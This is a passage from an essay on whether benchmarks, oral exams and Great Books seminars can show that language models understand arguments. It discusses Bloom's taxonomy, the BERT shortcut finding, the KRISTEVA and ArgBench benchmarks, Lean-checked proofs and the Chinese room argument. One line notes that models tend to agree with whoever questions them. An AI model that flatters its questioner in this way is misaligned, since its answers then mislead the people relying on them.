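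Benjamin Bloom, who wrote his doctorate under Tyler and worked in the examiner's office through the 1940s, tried to define those differences. Thurstone's rule had left the Board permanently short of new questions, and Bloom wanted universities to exchange them, according to *Taxonomies of Educational Objectives*. For that, examiners needed a shared way to describe what each question tested. A group of them took up the problem at a meeting in Boston in 1948, which led to *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (Bloom, Engelhart and colleagues, 1956), dedicated to Tyler.

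Teachers often say that they want students to "really understand". Bloom and colleagues asked what a student who really understands does that another student does not. They arranged the possible answers in six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. The lowest step of comprehension is translation, in which the student restates something in slightly different terms. The next step is interpretation, in which the student summarizes and explains it.

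Adler trusted restatement to expose verbalism, the habit of using words without understanding the thought behind them. Bloom's taxonomy classes restatement as translation, only one step above recall. Bloom's category of analysis, which includes finding the relationships among the parts of a text, is closer to what an examiner of arguments wants to test.

Bloom also studied the seminar. In 1947 he proposed a $1,500 study of how well discussion classes achieved the college's aims, and he and several collaborators sat in on classes. His colleagues on the faculty hated the resulting pamphlet. Joseph Schwab, a biologist, objected that Bloom seemed indifferent to the subject matter of the classes. Alfred Putnam, a mathematician, wrote that the work had seemed to be an inquiry into whether discussion worked but was really a statement that it did.

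Teachers had been making Schwab's objection about the whole Board. Walter Laves, who chaired the social sciences staff, complained in 1941 that teachers often had to reject the examiners' questions as inappropriate, and that examiners should be experts in the subject first and in testing second. *Teaching at a University of a Certain Sort* reproduces a 1950 letter to Tyler from Joseph Axelrod, who had worked as both a teacher and an examiner. Axelrod praised the quality of the Board's work but thought its independence had been bad for the college. The university's governing council abolished the Board as an independent office in April 1955. The teachers had won the argument about who should control examinations, though nobody had shown that the Board's scores were a poor guide to what students knew. But Laves's point about expertise also applies to anyone who writes a benchmark about Plato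 without having read much of his work.

### Many questions, and one change at a time

Part of the case for fixed tests is that they can include enough questions for weak evidence to add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that examinees who understand arguments get a certain kind of question right 60% of the time, and those who don't get it right 50% of the time. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 in favor of understanding, and a wrong one has a ratio of 0.8, so a single answer is very weak evidence. But an examinee who gets 60 out of 100 such questions right has a combined ratio of about 7.5. Over 290 questions, the length of Tyler's test, the same rate of success gives a ratio of about 340. An examiner can't ask that many questions in a half-hour conversation, so each one has to provide much stronger evidence.

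A hundred questions that all reward the same verbal habit provide little more evidence of understanding than one. An examiner can also ask only so many different questions about three lines of Epicurus. Long tests usually cover many arguments, so a good score is evidence of a general skill, but weaker evidence that a model has understood the particular argument the examiner cares about.

The format of a question also limits how strongly a right answer can show understanding. An examinee who guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so a right answer is at most twice as likely from someone who understands as from someone who guesses. With four options, it is at most four times as likely. But examiners who might disagree about what counts as a good answer in conversation must settle that disagreement before the test.

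Controlled changes deal with the problem of the shared trick. In two versions of the burgled sleeper, a thief empties a man's house while the man is in a dreamless sleep. The versions differ only in whether he wakes the next morning or dies in the night without waking. On Epicurus's premises, the theft is bad for the man who wakes, because he will feel the loss, but not for the man who dies, because he never will. A model that reacts to the word "asleep" will give the same answer both times and get one wrong, and a model that guesses will get both right only a quarter of the time.

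A student asked both versions in conversation would remember the first while answering the second and would notice what had changed. With a language model, the examiner can ask each version in a fresh conversation, so the model has no record of the other. The examiner can also ask each version fifty times, change the sleeper's name, and swap the order of the two possible answers. Psychologists need large groups of volunteers to get this much control.

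### The missing premise

The best-known example of what a controlled change can reveal is now mostly of historical interest. It involves the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a set of short arguments that each give a reason and a claim but omit the premise connecting them. The examinee chooses the missing premise, or warrant, from two candidates. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT, a language model released by Google the year before, scored 77% at its best. Untrained people averaged about 80%.

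Niven and Kao were surprised that BERT did so well and looked for another explanation. They found that certain words, including "not", appeared more often in the right warrants than in the wrong ones. A model could learn this pattern from the training examples without working out the logic of any of the arguments.

They then built a second version of the test in which these cues canceled out. For example, a question based on Epicurus might give the reason "the dead feel nothing" and the claim "death is not bad for the dead". The missing warrant is "only what people feel can be bad for them", and the wrong option is "things people never feel can still be bad for them". Reversing the claim to "death is bad for the dead", with everything else unchanged, makes the wrong option the right one. Across the pair, each warrant is right once and wrong once, so an examinee that looks only at the warrants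 will score exactly 50%.

Every model they tested scored at chance on the new version. They concluded that statistical cues entirely accounted for BERT's original result.

This episode supports both sides of the argument about fixed tests. The original test was fixed, and BERT scored almost as well as humans on it without having the skill it was meant to measure. But because the test was public and its scoring was exact, two researchers could find the fault, repair it and run the models again. If a panel had interviewed BERT and been impressed, it would have been much harder to find out why. The result applies to models from 2019 and is not evidence about current ones.

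### Close reading as multiple choice

*KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a fixed test of what a Great Books student does with a passage. It began with 49 essays from three examinations in an introductory literature course. In each essay, a student did a close reading of a short passage. The researchers dropped essays with grades below 80% and used revised versions where students had submitted them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted the claims in the remaining essays, such as which metaphor a student had picked out and what purpose it served. For most questions, another OpenAI model, o1-preview, then wrote three less convincing alternatives to the student's answer. This produced 1,331 multiple-choice questions of 11 types.

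The question types follow the steps of a method the University of Texas at Austin uses to teach close reading. The early questions ask which stylistic features a passage has and where they are. Later ones ask what a feature is for, which historical or literary contexts matter, and how a feature and a context relate to each other.

Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, scored highest of the 19 models that Sui and colleagues tested, at 69.7%. The weakest scored 49.7%, and guessing would score about 25%. The models could nearly always locate a feature in the passage, with scores up to 98.6%. They were much worse at naming its type, where none scored above 49.3%, and at matching features to the contexts that help explain them, where the best scored 47%.

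Three doctoral students in the humanities answered a sample of the same questions. Sui and colleagues report that people beat the best model on 10 of the 11 question types, but they used the highest of the three students' scores for each type. The students averaged 65.6% overall, four points below Phi-4. Their average was higher than the best model's score on only three types and tied it on a fourth. On questions that asked which feature of a passage was the most significant, one student scored 75% and the other two got nothing right.

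Those zeros probably reflect the small number of questions each person answered, but they also point to a problem with the answer key. Sui and colleagues accept that no interpretation of a literary work is objectively correct, only more or less reasonable, and they had the instructor check that each right answer allowed for three worse ones. But for a question about which metaphor matters most, the answer marked right is still what one first-year student wrote in an essay that an instructor liked, and a doctoral student who disagrees may be a better reader than that first-year student.

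Another worry, which Sui and colleagues mention, is that other language models may find the questions easier than people do because a language model wrote the wrong answers. Niven and Kao's work suggests checking this by showing a model the four options without the passage and counting how often it still picks the right one.

### Forty-six tasks about arguments

Close reading is only part of understanding an argument. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) covers much more of the rest by putting 33 existing datasets into a common form. Its 46 tasks test five skills: finding the parts of an argument in a text, recognizing its perspective, judging its quality, classifying its reasoning, and generating new arguments. The tasks include deciding whether one sentence supports or attacks another, identifying a fallacy, and writing a counterargument.

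Ajjour and colleagues tested eleven models, the newest from 2025. They scored most tasks by F1, which reaches its maximum of 1 when a model finds every example of a category and labels nothing else as an example. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, averaging 0.633 across the five skills when the prompt included four worked examples. Its scores included 0.597 for finding the parts of arguments, 0.664 for perspective, 0.560 for reasoning and 0.477 for judging quality, the weakest skill for nearly all the stronger models.

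The fifth skill, generating arguments, pulls the average up. No fixed key can cover every good counterargument, so for these tasks the score measures how similar in meaning the model's text is to a reference answer. Every model scored between about 0.79 and 0.87 on this measure. Without these tasks, GPT-4.1's average falls to about 0.57. Ajjour and colleagues also paid three people to rate counterarguments from four models that they had trained further on the task. The raters gave Mistral-22b 3.5 out of 5 for the quality of its argumentation and Phi-3.5 only 2.3. The automatic scores put these two models in the same order as the raters did, but were nearly equal, at 0.825 and 0.791.

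Some of the low reasoning scores had little to do with the models' ability to reason. When the researchers told models to think step by step, GPT-4.1's reasoning score fell from 0.556 to 0.465. Another model, Qwen3-32b, failed to finish its chain of thought on 78% of the reasoning items. An examiner in conversation would have given it more time or asked for its conclusion.

*ArgBench* also includes the task of choosing between two warrants, taken from the dataset in which Niven and Kao found the misleading cues. They had asked other researchers to adopt the balanced version as the standard. The cues may matter less here, because BERT learned to use them by training on the dataset's examples, and the models in the main experiment had no such training. Still, a high score on that task would be easier to interpret if the wording of the options gave no clue to the answer.

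Neither benchmark's scores fairly reflect what models can do at the end of 2026. Most of the models tested on *KRISTEVA* came out in 2024, and the best one in *ArgBench* has had several successors. The weaknesses they showed may have disappeared or changed. The test designs are less dated than the scores, since anyone with access to a new model can run both tests on it, which nobody can do with the half-hour orals of June 1931.

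A good score on a fixed test would still leave some doubt about whether a model understands. The model might correctly answer questions that would show a person understood an idea, then fail to use the idea elsewhere. Some researchers call this pattern Potemkin understanding. Fixed tests can also include questions about using the idea, but the test writers have to think of them in advance.

### Questions with more than one good answer

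Some researchers who accept the case for common tasks want to drop the single right answer. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, propose benchmarks in which a model writes an interpretation and literary scholars assess it. Their proposal relies on the fact that a scholar can reject a reading and still recognize that it is well supported.

Their example comes from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". Old Madam Bæk arrives in Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the new Jerusalem, then describes ordinary streets with none of the gold and jewels in the Book of Revelation. One reader may connect the image with her failing health and approaching death. Another may find it funny that she would inspect heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen. Both readings can be right, and a multiple-choice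 question that accepted only one would penalize a good reader who chose the other.

Hershcovich and colleagues would have each scholar judge three things separately: whether the response contains plain errors, such as an invented quotation; how well it connects accurate evidence to its interpretation and deals with alternatives; and how plausible the scholar finds the interpretation. The benchmark would keep every scholar's verdict rather than reduce them to a majority vote. The researchers also suggest follow-up questions for the scholars to ask, such as how an expression's role differs when it recurs in another passage.

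This version of the fixed test borrows a good deal from the oral examination. Every model gets the same opening task and the criteria are written down, but an expert then questions the model about its answer. This would fix the narrowness of Thurstone's rule, because scholars who disagree about a reading might still agree on how well a model has defended it. Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether scholars make that judgment reliably enough to evaluate models. Expert questioning would also cost far more than an answer key. The distinction between whether a view is right and how well it is defended is just as natural for most arguments in philosophy. For example, few people who grade essays on Epicurus think he was right, but they do not mark down students who do.

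### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a kind of fixed test with almost none of these problems. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms or earlier results. It rejects vague phrases and appeals to what is obvious. People still have to confirm that the theorem as written for the computer is the one they meant, but after that the marking is very reliable.

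In 2026 language models began to pass this test on problems that no human had solved. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about the limits of quantum computers. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question cannot, on most inputs, manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's system, which ran on an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had read and understood it.

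Recitation cannot explain a result like this. A model can repeat the standard case for Epicurus because thousands of people have written it down, but nobody had written down a proof of this conjecture. The training data surely contained many of the techniques, as a mathematician's education does, but they still had to be combined in a way that worked. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because if each of a hundred steps offered only ten choices, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> sequences to try.

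The share of models that only recite and would still pass is about as close to zero as any test can bring it, so passing is strong evidence of more than recitation. Adler's worry about students who talk in remembered phrases therefore can't be true of language models in general. Some of them, at least sometimes, combine reasons into a new argument that holds.

It is less clear how much more the evidence shows. A system that can consult a checker while it works may try many bad steps for every good one, and so rely on the checker for some of the judgment one would expect from a person who understands. The certificate also doesn't show whether the system could explain the idea of the proof, or see what would happen to the theorem if one assumption were removed, so an examiner would have to ask.

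Mathematicians have their own reasons for not treating a solution as the goal. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a joint declaration, which Tao (2026), one of the 25, published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. The medalists accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

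They argue that a famous problem used to be a good landmark because nobody could solve it without new ideas. Once someone had solved it, other mathematicians spent years giving talks, discussing the result and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. A solution was a reliable sign of understanding because people had no way to get one without it. If a company can produce solutions in bulk and announce them in a rush, with no time to isolate the new methods, a problem can be solved without anyone gaining that understanding.

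The point about proxies also applies to whether a model understands, though the medallists are discussing whether mathematicians will understand the results. A test result is evidence of understanding only while understanding is the most likely way to get it, and that can change when a new kind of examinee takes the test.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding has changed before. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that runs to thousands of pages and that no individual can fully absorb. He does not consider it a defect if a "village of mathematicians" has to interpret what an AI system produces. His example shows that people have long accepted proofs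 that no single person understands as a whole, so it is a little odd to require a machine to understand a whole proof before crediting it with any understanding.

None of this gives examiners a checker for the arguments in the great books. It would be easy to write Epicurus's three lines in Lean and have the computer confirm that the conclusion follows, but it is hard to decide what to write. The first premise might mean that nothing is bad for people at a given moment unless they feel it at that moment, or that nothing is bad for them unless they feel it or its effects at some time. Being dead is not bad under either reading. Under the first reading, the burglary does the sleeper no harm until he wakes, whereas under the second it is bad for him from the start, because he will wake. Lean would accept a valid proof from either premise, so someone would have to go back to Epicurus to decide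 which he held.

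## The case that the seminar teaches and does not measure

Adler and the Board of Examinations disagreed about how to examine students, but both wanted to know what the students understood. Many people who lead Great Books seminars think instead that a seminar exists to make people better readers and better partners in conversation, and that anyone who uses one as a test misunderstands its purpose.

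One of the clearest examples is the Basic Program at the University of Chicago Graham School, a four-year course for adults in which groups of ten to twenty typically spend three hours a week on authors from Homer to Toni Morrison. It has no tests, papers or grades. The school describes the program's sole purpose as giving people opportunities for "discovery, deep reflection, and respectful dialogue". Those who finish all four years receive the same certificate whether or not they followed the argument of Plato's *Meno*, and the program does not try to distinguish between them.

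In *Great Books*, Walden describes the main goal of such courses as forming the habits of a good interlocutor, including attention to the text and to the other people at the table. Instructors should teach these habits so thoroughly that the students no longer need an instructor. Having these habits is different from understanding a particular argument. A student might understand exactly why Epicurus thought death harmless and still interrupt everyone, while the best listener in the class might fail to follow the argument. It also takes months to see whether a habit has formed, so an examiner who visits for half an hour can't test for it.

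### Questions the leader has not settled

The Great Books Foundation began with adult reading groups and now also trains schoolteachers. It calls its method shared inquiry. Everyone reads the text beforehand, supports interpretations with evidence from it and responds directly to the other participants. The leader asks questions and offers no interpretation, according to the foundation's *What Is Shared Inquiry*.

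The rules for choosing questions are strict. A teacher who took the training recalls in *Literature Discussions with Full Participation II* (2012) that leaders could ask only questions they were somewhat unsure how to answer. According to ASCD's *Read, Discuss, Reread*, trainers in Junior Great Books, the foundation's program for schools, tell teachers to look for questions that are specific to the text and have more than one good answer that the text can support. Huber (2005) gives the same advice to students and teachers at Mercer University in Georgia in *What is a Good Great Books discussion?* His opening question is one he has thought about for a long time without reaching a final answer.

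Epicurus is a good example. In his letter on death, he argued that death is nothing to us, but his will, preserved by the same ancient biographer, provides for his friends to celebrate his birthday every year. A leader could read both documents many times and still not know why he cared about that. He may have wanted to please his friends, who would still be alive to enjoy the dinner, or he may never have fully believed his own argument.

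Nobody can write an answer key for a question like this, but a leader who hasn't settled on an answer can still recognize a bad one. A student who says that Epicurus hoped to watch the party from the afterlife has misunderstood him. The Great Books Foundation tells teachers that discussion gives them "authentic insight" into what students comprehend. In *Build a Culture of Questioning in Your Classroom*, it also accepts that factual questions can show when a student is struggling, although it would rather spend the discussion on other things. So seminar leaders do find out which students are lost, though they don't want to grade them on it.

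People in a good seminar listen generously, which is a bigger obstacle to grading. Huber quotes Cary Stickney, a tutor at St. John's College, who praised a class for hearing one another's words as "saying the best thing they can mean". Suppose a student says that death did not trouble Epicurus because it is natural. A generous classmate may take this to mean that death is the natural end of all feeling, and the discussion continues with a better argument than the student had. An examiner has to find out what the student meant, and the classmate's interpretation obscures it.

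This kind of listening is difficult even for people who believe in it. In 1936 Hutchins set up a Committee on Liberal Arts that included Adler, as well as McKeon, Buchanan and Barr, who had all examined his General Honors students. They quarreled so badly over what to read and how to read it that the general meetings soon stopped. According to one account in *Education for Everybody*, a chapter on the history of Great Books teaching, some of them tried to read a work of Aristotle together and accused one another of distorting it.

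### How Great Books colleges judge their students

St. John's, which Barr and Buchanan rebuilt around the seminar, still has to tell students how they are doing. One way is the don rag, where a student's tutors discuss the student in the third person while he or she listens. In St. John's College's *Don Rags*, one sophomore jokingly calls it "judgment day" but says that most of the feedback is constructive. Matt Davis, a dean at the college, values the practice partly because a student who improves also helps the rest of the class.

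The tutors have watched the student in class and know much that a visiting examiner could not learn. But a don rag produces advice for one person, and it would be hard to tell from the don rags of two students with different tutors which of them had understood Aristotle better.

St. John's College uses another procedure when it needs a verdict. According to its *Evaluation of Academic Performance*, three tutors pass or fail each master's essay, and the tutor who advised the student on it cannot be one of them. Adler took much the same precaution when he invited outsiders to examine his students.

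Shimer, a very small college in Illinois that kept most of Hutchins's reading list, is the best counterexample to the claim that seminars and tests can't be combined. Its classes had no more than twelve students, and performance in class often counted for over half of a course grade. To graduate, students also had to pass at least two comprehensive examinations. Each involved a week of reading and writing exercises and an oral part, often a seminar.

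Shimer's teachers were as committed to shared inquiry as anyone, and they saw no contradiction in using it to examine students. But they also had a week of each student's written work to consider alongside the discussion, so their practice doesn't show that a seminar alone would be a good test.

In North Central College's *The Socratic Method At The Shimer Great Books School* (2018), David Shiner, who taught at Shimer for forty years, says that students sometimes arrive sure they have understood the reading and discover in class that they haven't. For Shiner, the point is that the students find this out about themselves and can do something about it. He doesn't discuss whether a teacher could also have measured it.

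Universities increasingly want numerical scores. In *Qualitative Narrative Assessment*, Burk and DiMattio collect reports from six institutions that have core-text courses and tried written narratives alongside scores or in place of them. They think narratives convey a student's growing maturity better than scores do, but admit that narratives are unwieldy.

About 3,800 first-year students a year take two seminar courses on classic texts at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In 2015, 17 of the teachers, working mostly in pairs, rated the thinking in randomly chosen papers from 0 to 4 and wrote a narrative about each. They differed so widely on some papers that seven teachers reassessed six of those papers with a more detailed scoring guide. Many of the team's meetings turned into arguments about what the terms in the guide meant, and whether "critical thinking" was even the right name for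 what the courses taught. The teachers also gave up on a plan to measure students' progress from the first course to the second.

These teachers disagreed about final term papers, which they had chosen because they wanted objective evidence of what students had learned. Nobody in the project graded the seminar conversations. The teachers' difficulties show how hard it is to score open-ended thinking even when it is written down. A conversation might be harder to score, because it moves quickly and several people contribute to it, or easier, because the teacher can ask what the student meant.

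### Was the Chicago course shallow?

If the seminar's purpose is to form readers, critics can fairly ask whether it does. Lawrence Kimpton, who succeeded Hutchins as head of the university in 1951, thought the Chicago course was a joke that made no intellectual contribution. In a recollection reproduced in *Education for Everybody*, he says he used to tease Hutchins about how "superficial and shallow" it was, and Hutchins would answer, "Well, it's better than getting drunk."

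Kimpton is a biased source, since he had little sympathy for Hutchins's curriculum and took the college back toward a more conventional one. He also seems to have taken a joke as a serious admission. The sociologist Edward Shils, who watched Hutchins teach, remembered questions that made students realize their first thoughts were not enough.

But Kimpton's complaint was an old one. When Erskine's colleagues at Columbia objected to the pace of his course, he replied that these books had been the bestsellers of ancient times, and that their first readers got through them quickly, perhaps overnight, without waiting for scholars to lecture on them. He wanted his students to read them the same way and form their opinions at once.

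That reply is good for Homer but poor for Aristotle, whose surviving works probably began as material for teaching his own students. Anyone who formed an opinion of the *Metaphysics* overnight would probably have formed a bad one. Erskine was defending the course as a way to get people reading, and it may have done that very well while leaving them with a shallow understanding of each book. Huber, who sides with the defenders, shares this worry. Students often want to move on from the opening question to several others, and he thinks the discussion then stays at the level of "vague recognition". He would rather they stayed with one question for longer.

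### What discussion does for comprehension

Better evidence comes from schools. *Examining the Effects of Classroom Discussion on Students' Comprehension of Text*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Murphy, Wilkinson and colleagues, pooled the results of many earlier studies. It compared several approaches to discussion, including Junior Great Books, by their effects on how much teachers and students talked and on how well individual students understood texts and reasoned about them.

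Several approaches got students talking much more and teachers talking less, and several substantially improved comprehension. But more student talk did not reliably bring better comprehension, and few approaches improved critical thinking and reasoning much. Effect sizes depended on the study's design, what it measured and how able the students were. Most of the studies involved children of about nine to twelve, so they are only indirect evidence about undergraduates reading Mill.

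The gap between talk and comprehension makes it hard to grade a discussion by watching it. If students can talk a great deal more without understanding more, a lively seminar is weak evidence that anybody has followed the book. Murphy and colleagues could find this gap only because the studies measured comprehension separately from talk.

Some kinds of talk may be better signs of a productive discussion than others. In *What the discourse tells us*, Soter, Wilkinson and colleagues examined nine approaches to small-group discussion and suggested four such signs. Two are authentic questions, to which the asker does not already have an answer, and uptake, in which a speaker's question builds on what someone else has just said. The others are elaborated explanations and a high density of reasoning words, such as "because" and "if".

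Reasoning words and long explanations would be almost useless as evidence that a language model has followed an argument, because it can easily produce both even when it hasn't. Authentic questions and uptake are more promising because the examiner can supply them.

### Great Books teachers on AI

Lin Atnip, a St. John's tutor who also teaches in the Basic Program, discussed AI with the dean of the University of Chicago Graham School in late 2025. She enjoys talking with ChatGPT and finds it disturbing how well it imitates human conversation. Her colleagues who teach undergraduates are struggling with students who have it do all their writing. She worries that if people become intelligent partly through effort, they may lose abilities they no longer exercise. She acknowledges that Plato had a similar worry about writing and that people have always used tools to think.

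Atnip had argued with friends about how closely machine intelligence resembles human intelligence, and could not find satisfying words for the difference she sensed. So she designed a course on the question, with readings from Plato, Wittgenstein and Turing. She raises the possibility that real intelligence requires desire. This idea fits the seminar, since people search together only if they want to know something. It matters less for an examination, because a student who is bored by Epicurus can still follow his argument.

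In *Large Language Models and the New Scholasticism*, published in Front Porch Republic, the historian of education Campbell Scribner compares classroom uses of chatbots to medieval forms of dialogue. One was the quodlibet, in which an audience put awkward questions to a professor, who had to answer on the spot. Scribner thinks that students who try to catch a chatbot out in this way become absorbed in its shortcomings and lose sight of wisdom and character, which he considers the real ends of education. That may well be a fair criticism of a lesson, but an examiner who wants to know whether a model understands an argument has good reason to study its shortcomings.

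### What an examiner can borrow

The strongest reason not to grade a seminar is that grading might make students learn less. In ASCD's *From Great Texts to Great Thinking*, a school librarian who leads discussions says that true learning is about satisfying one's own wondering, not the test maker. Students who know their grade depends on the conversation have a reason to hide confusion, and Shiner thinks students gain most when they admit it.

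An ordinary conversation does not change a language model's weights, so the same model begins the next one, unless its developer later uses the transcript for training. The seminar therefore cannot shape how the model reads afterward, but it may still help show what the model understands.

The seminar's style of questioning probably carries over to testing models. An examiner can ask which passage supports a claim and follow up on whatever the answer leaves vague. The rule that leaders must be in doubt also helps, because models tend to agree with whoever is questioning them. An examiner who favors one explanation of Epicurus's will may reveal it in the wording of a question, a risk that an undecided examiner avoids. Eva Brann, a longtime tutor, told St. John's College that a good tutor has to control what she knows, or even forget it, and does not say very much. That is also good advice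 for an examiner who is asking questions, though the examiner will need the knowledge again to judge the answers.

The shared search is much harder to carry over to a test. In a good seminar, one person offers a partial idea, someone else improves it, and by the end nobody needs to know whose idea it was. If an examiner worked with a model this way, the transcript might end with an excellent account of why Epicurus provided for his birthday party, but the examiner might have supplied the most important part of it.

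## The case that answers alone cannot show understanding

Some philosophers and linguists doubt that a machine's answers, however good, can show that it understands. They have imagined machines that would answer as well as any student but, they say, would understand nothing.

If such a machine took an examination, a pass would be no evidence of understanding, because the machine would pass as often as someone who understood. How much this should worry an examiner depends on whether the machine could exist and whether a language model resembles it.

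### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but any reader knows that he didn't. The programs could give the same answer because Schank had supplied them with general information about restaurants. Some researchers said that the programs literally understood the stories.

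In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle replied by imagining himself in the computer's place. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for choosing which symbols to send back. The rules identify each symbol only by its shape. He doesn't know that one sheet is a story, that another has questions about it, or that the symbols he sends back are answers. In time the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still has no idea that the story is about a hamburger.

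The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols by their shapes, according to rules.
2. A person could follow any such rules without knowing what the symbols mean.
3. Someone who doesn't know what the symbols mean doesn't understand the story.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this narrow conclusion from Searle's broader one, that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can only simulate. An examiner needs to address only the narrow conclusion.

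The best-known objection is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics said that the man's head would then hold two systems, one for each language. Searle thought the Chinese one would know only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". He added that by the critics' reasoning the stomach might understand things too, since digestion can be described as information processing.

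The stomach is a poor comparison because it can't answer questions about Epicurus. The man's failure to follow the conversation is also weaker evidence than it seems that the whole system can't follow it. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, and a computer does about two calculations per weight to produce one token. A man doing one calculation a second without sleeping would need about two thousand years for each token.

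The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a related reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Some of Searle's critics say that his story makes people picture a very simple program. They argue that a program that answered so well and was small enough to exist would need to represent abstract concepts and have some ability to reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to conclude that a compact program would be conscious when a gigantic one that gave the same answers would not.

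Suppose people outside the room question it in Chinese about both versions of the burgled sleeper example, and it answers both correctly. The rules must somehow register whether the sleeper will wake and how that affects the conclusion, even if the man following them never notices. Searle would say they register only shapes. But then understanding, in his sense, makes no difference to any answer, and no examination could detect it in anybody. Buchanan and Barr could assume their students knew what ordinary words meant. They went to Chicago to find out whether the students could tell which claims supported which, and the answers were evidence about that.

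### Block's stored conversations

Searle didn't say much about what was in his rulebook. A year later the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described the crudest one that would work. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's remarks make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator replies, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

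The machine would pass any oral examination of up to an hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He credits any wit in its answers to the programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He rules out only processing as poor as looking up stored replies, and would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology worked quite differently from ours.

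Block's machine could not be built. Block himself reports an estimate that an hour's test would require 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and that one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He is right, but an examiner doesn't need a definition. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads Turing as claiming only that a machine's ability to converse with people gives good grounds for thinking it intelligent, and a machine that can't be built doesn't weaken those grounds.

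The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has calculated how long a physical table of replies could sustain a conversation. He assumes that English speech carries about 5 bits of information per word, so a conversation at 200 words a minute carries about 17 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, gave a machine 10<sup>200</sup> bits of storage, far more than the universe could hold, and found that it would run out after about 140 words, in less than a minute. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, reduced the limit to about 27 seconds by accounting for the time signals take to cross the machine. With a trillion bits in every cubic centimeter, a machine a mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

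The Chicago orals lasted half an hour. If the examiner spoke for ten of those minutes, then at Shieber's rate a table of stored replies would need about 10<sup>3000</sup> entries to cover everything the examiner might say.

This doesn't rule out every kind of memorizing. Shieber also argues that doing well on a sample of conversations is strong evidence of general ability. By his formula, a machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would have about one chance in 10<sup>27</sup> of handling three quarters of a sample of 1,000. But the formula applies only if the sample is chosen at random from all possible conversations, and examiners tend to favor certain questions. Block himself suggested that a hybrid machine, with a fairly small store of conversations and some tricks like Eliza's, might do as well as most people.

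The hybrid is much closer to what people suspect of language models. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, the default explanation that evidence has to overcome. They take it seriously because neural networks can memorize a great deal. In experiments, networks have learned random labels for millions of items, with no underlying rule to discover. Millière and Buckner still think that language models do more than memorize, because the models can also flexibly blend patterns from their training data into something new.

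*Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12, which is always right within its range but cannot give 13 × 12. The clearest cases of a language model going beyond stored answers are computer-checked proofs of open conjectures. For an argument in a famous book, the examiner has to think of a question that the model cannot answer from stored text, and it is much harder to know whether a question meets that condition.

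### Bender and Koller's octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller are concerned more with what a machine could have learned from than with how it produces its answers. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place.

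The octopus manages small talk, and when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get by with congratulations. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to. They argue that meaning connects words to something outside language, and that anyone who learns only from text sees only the words and can't learn from them what they connect to.

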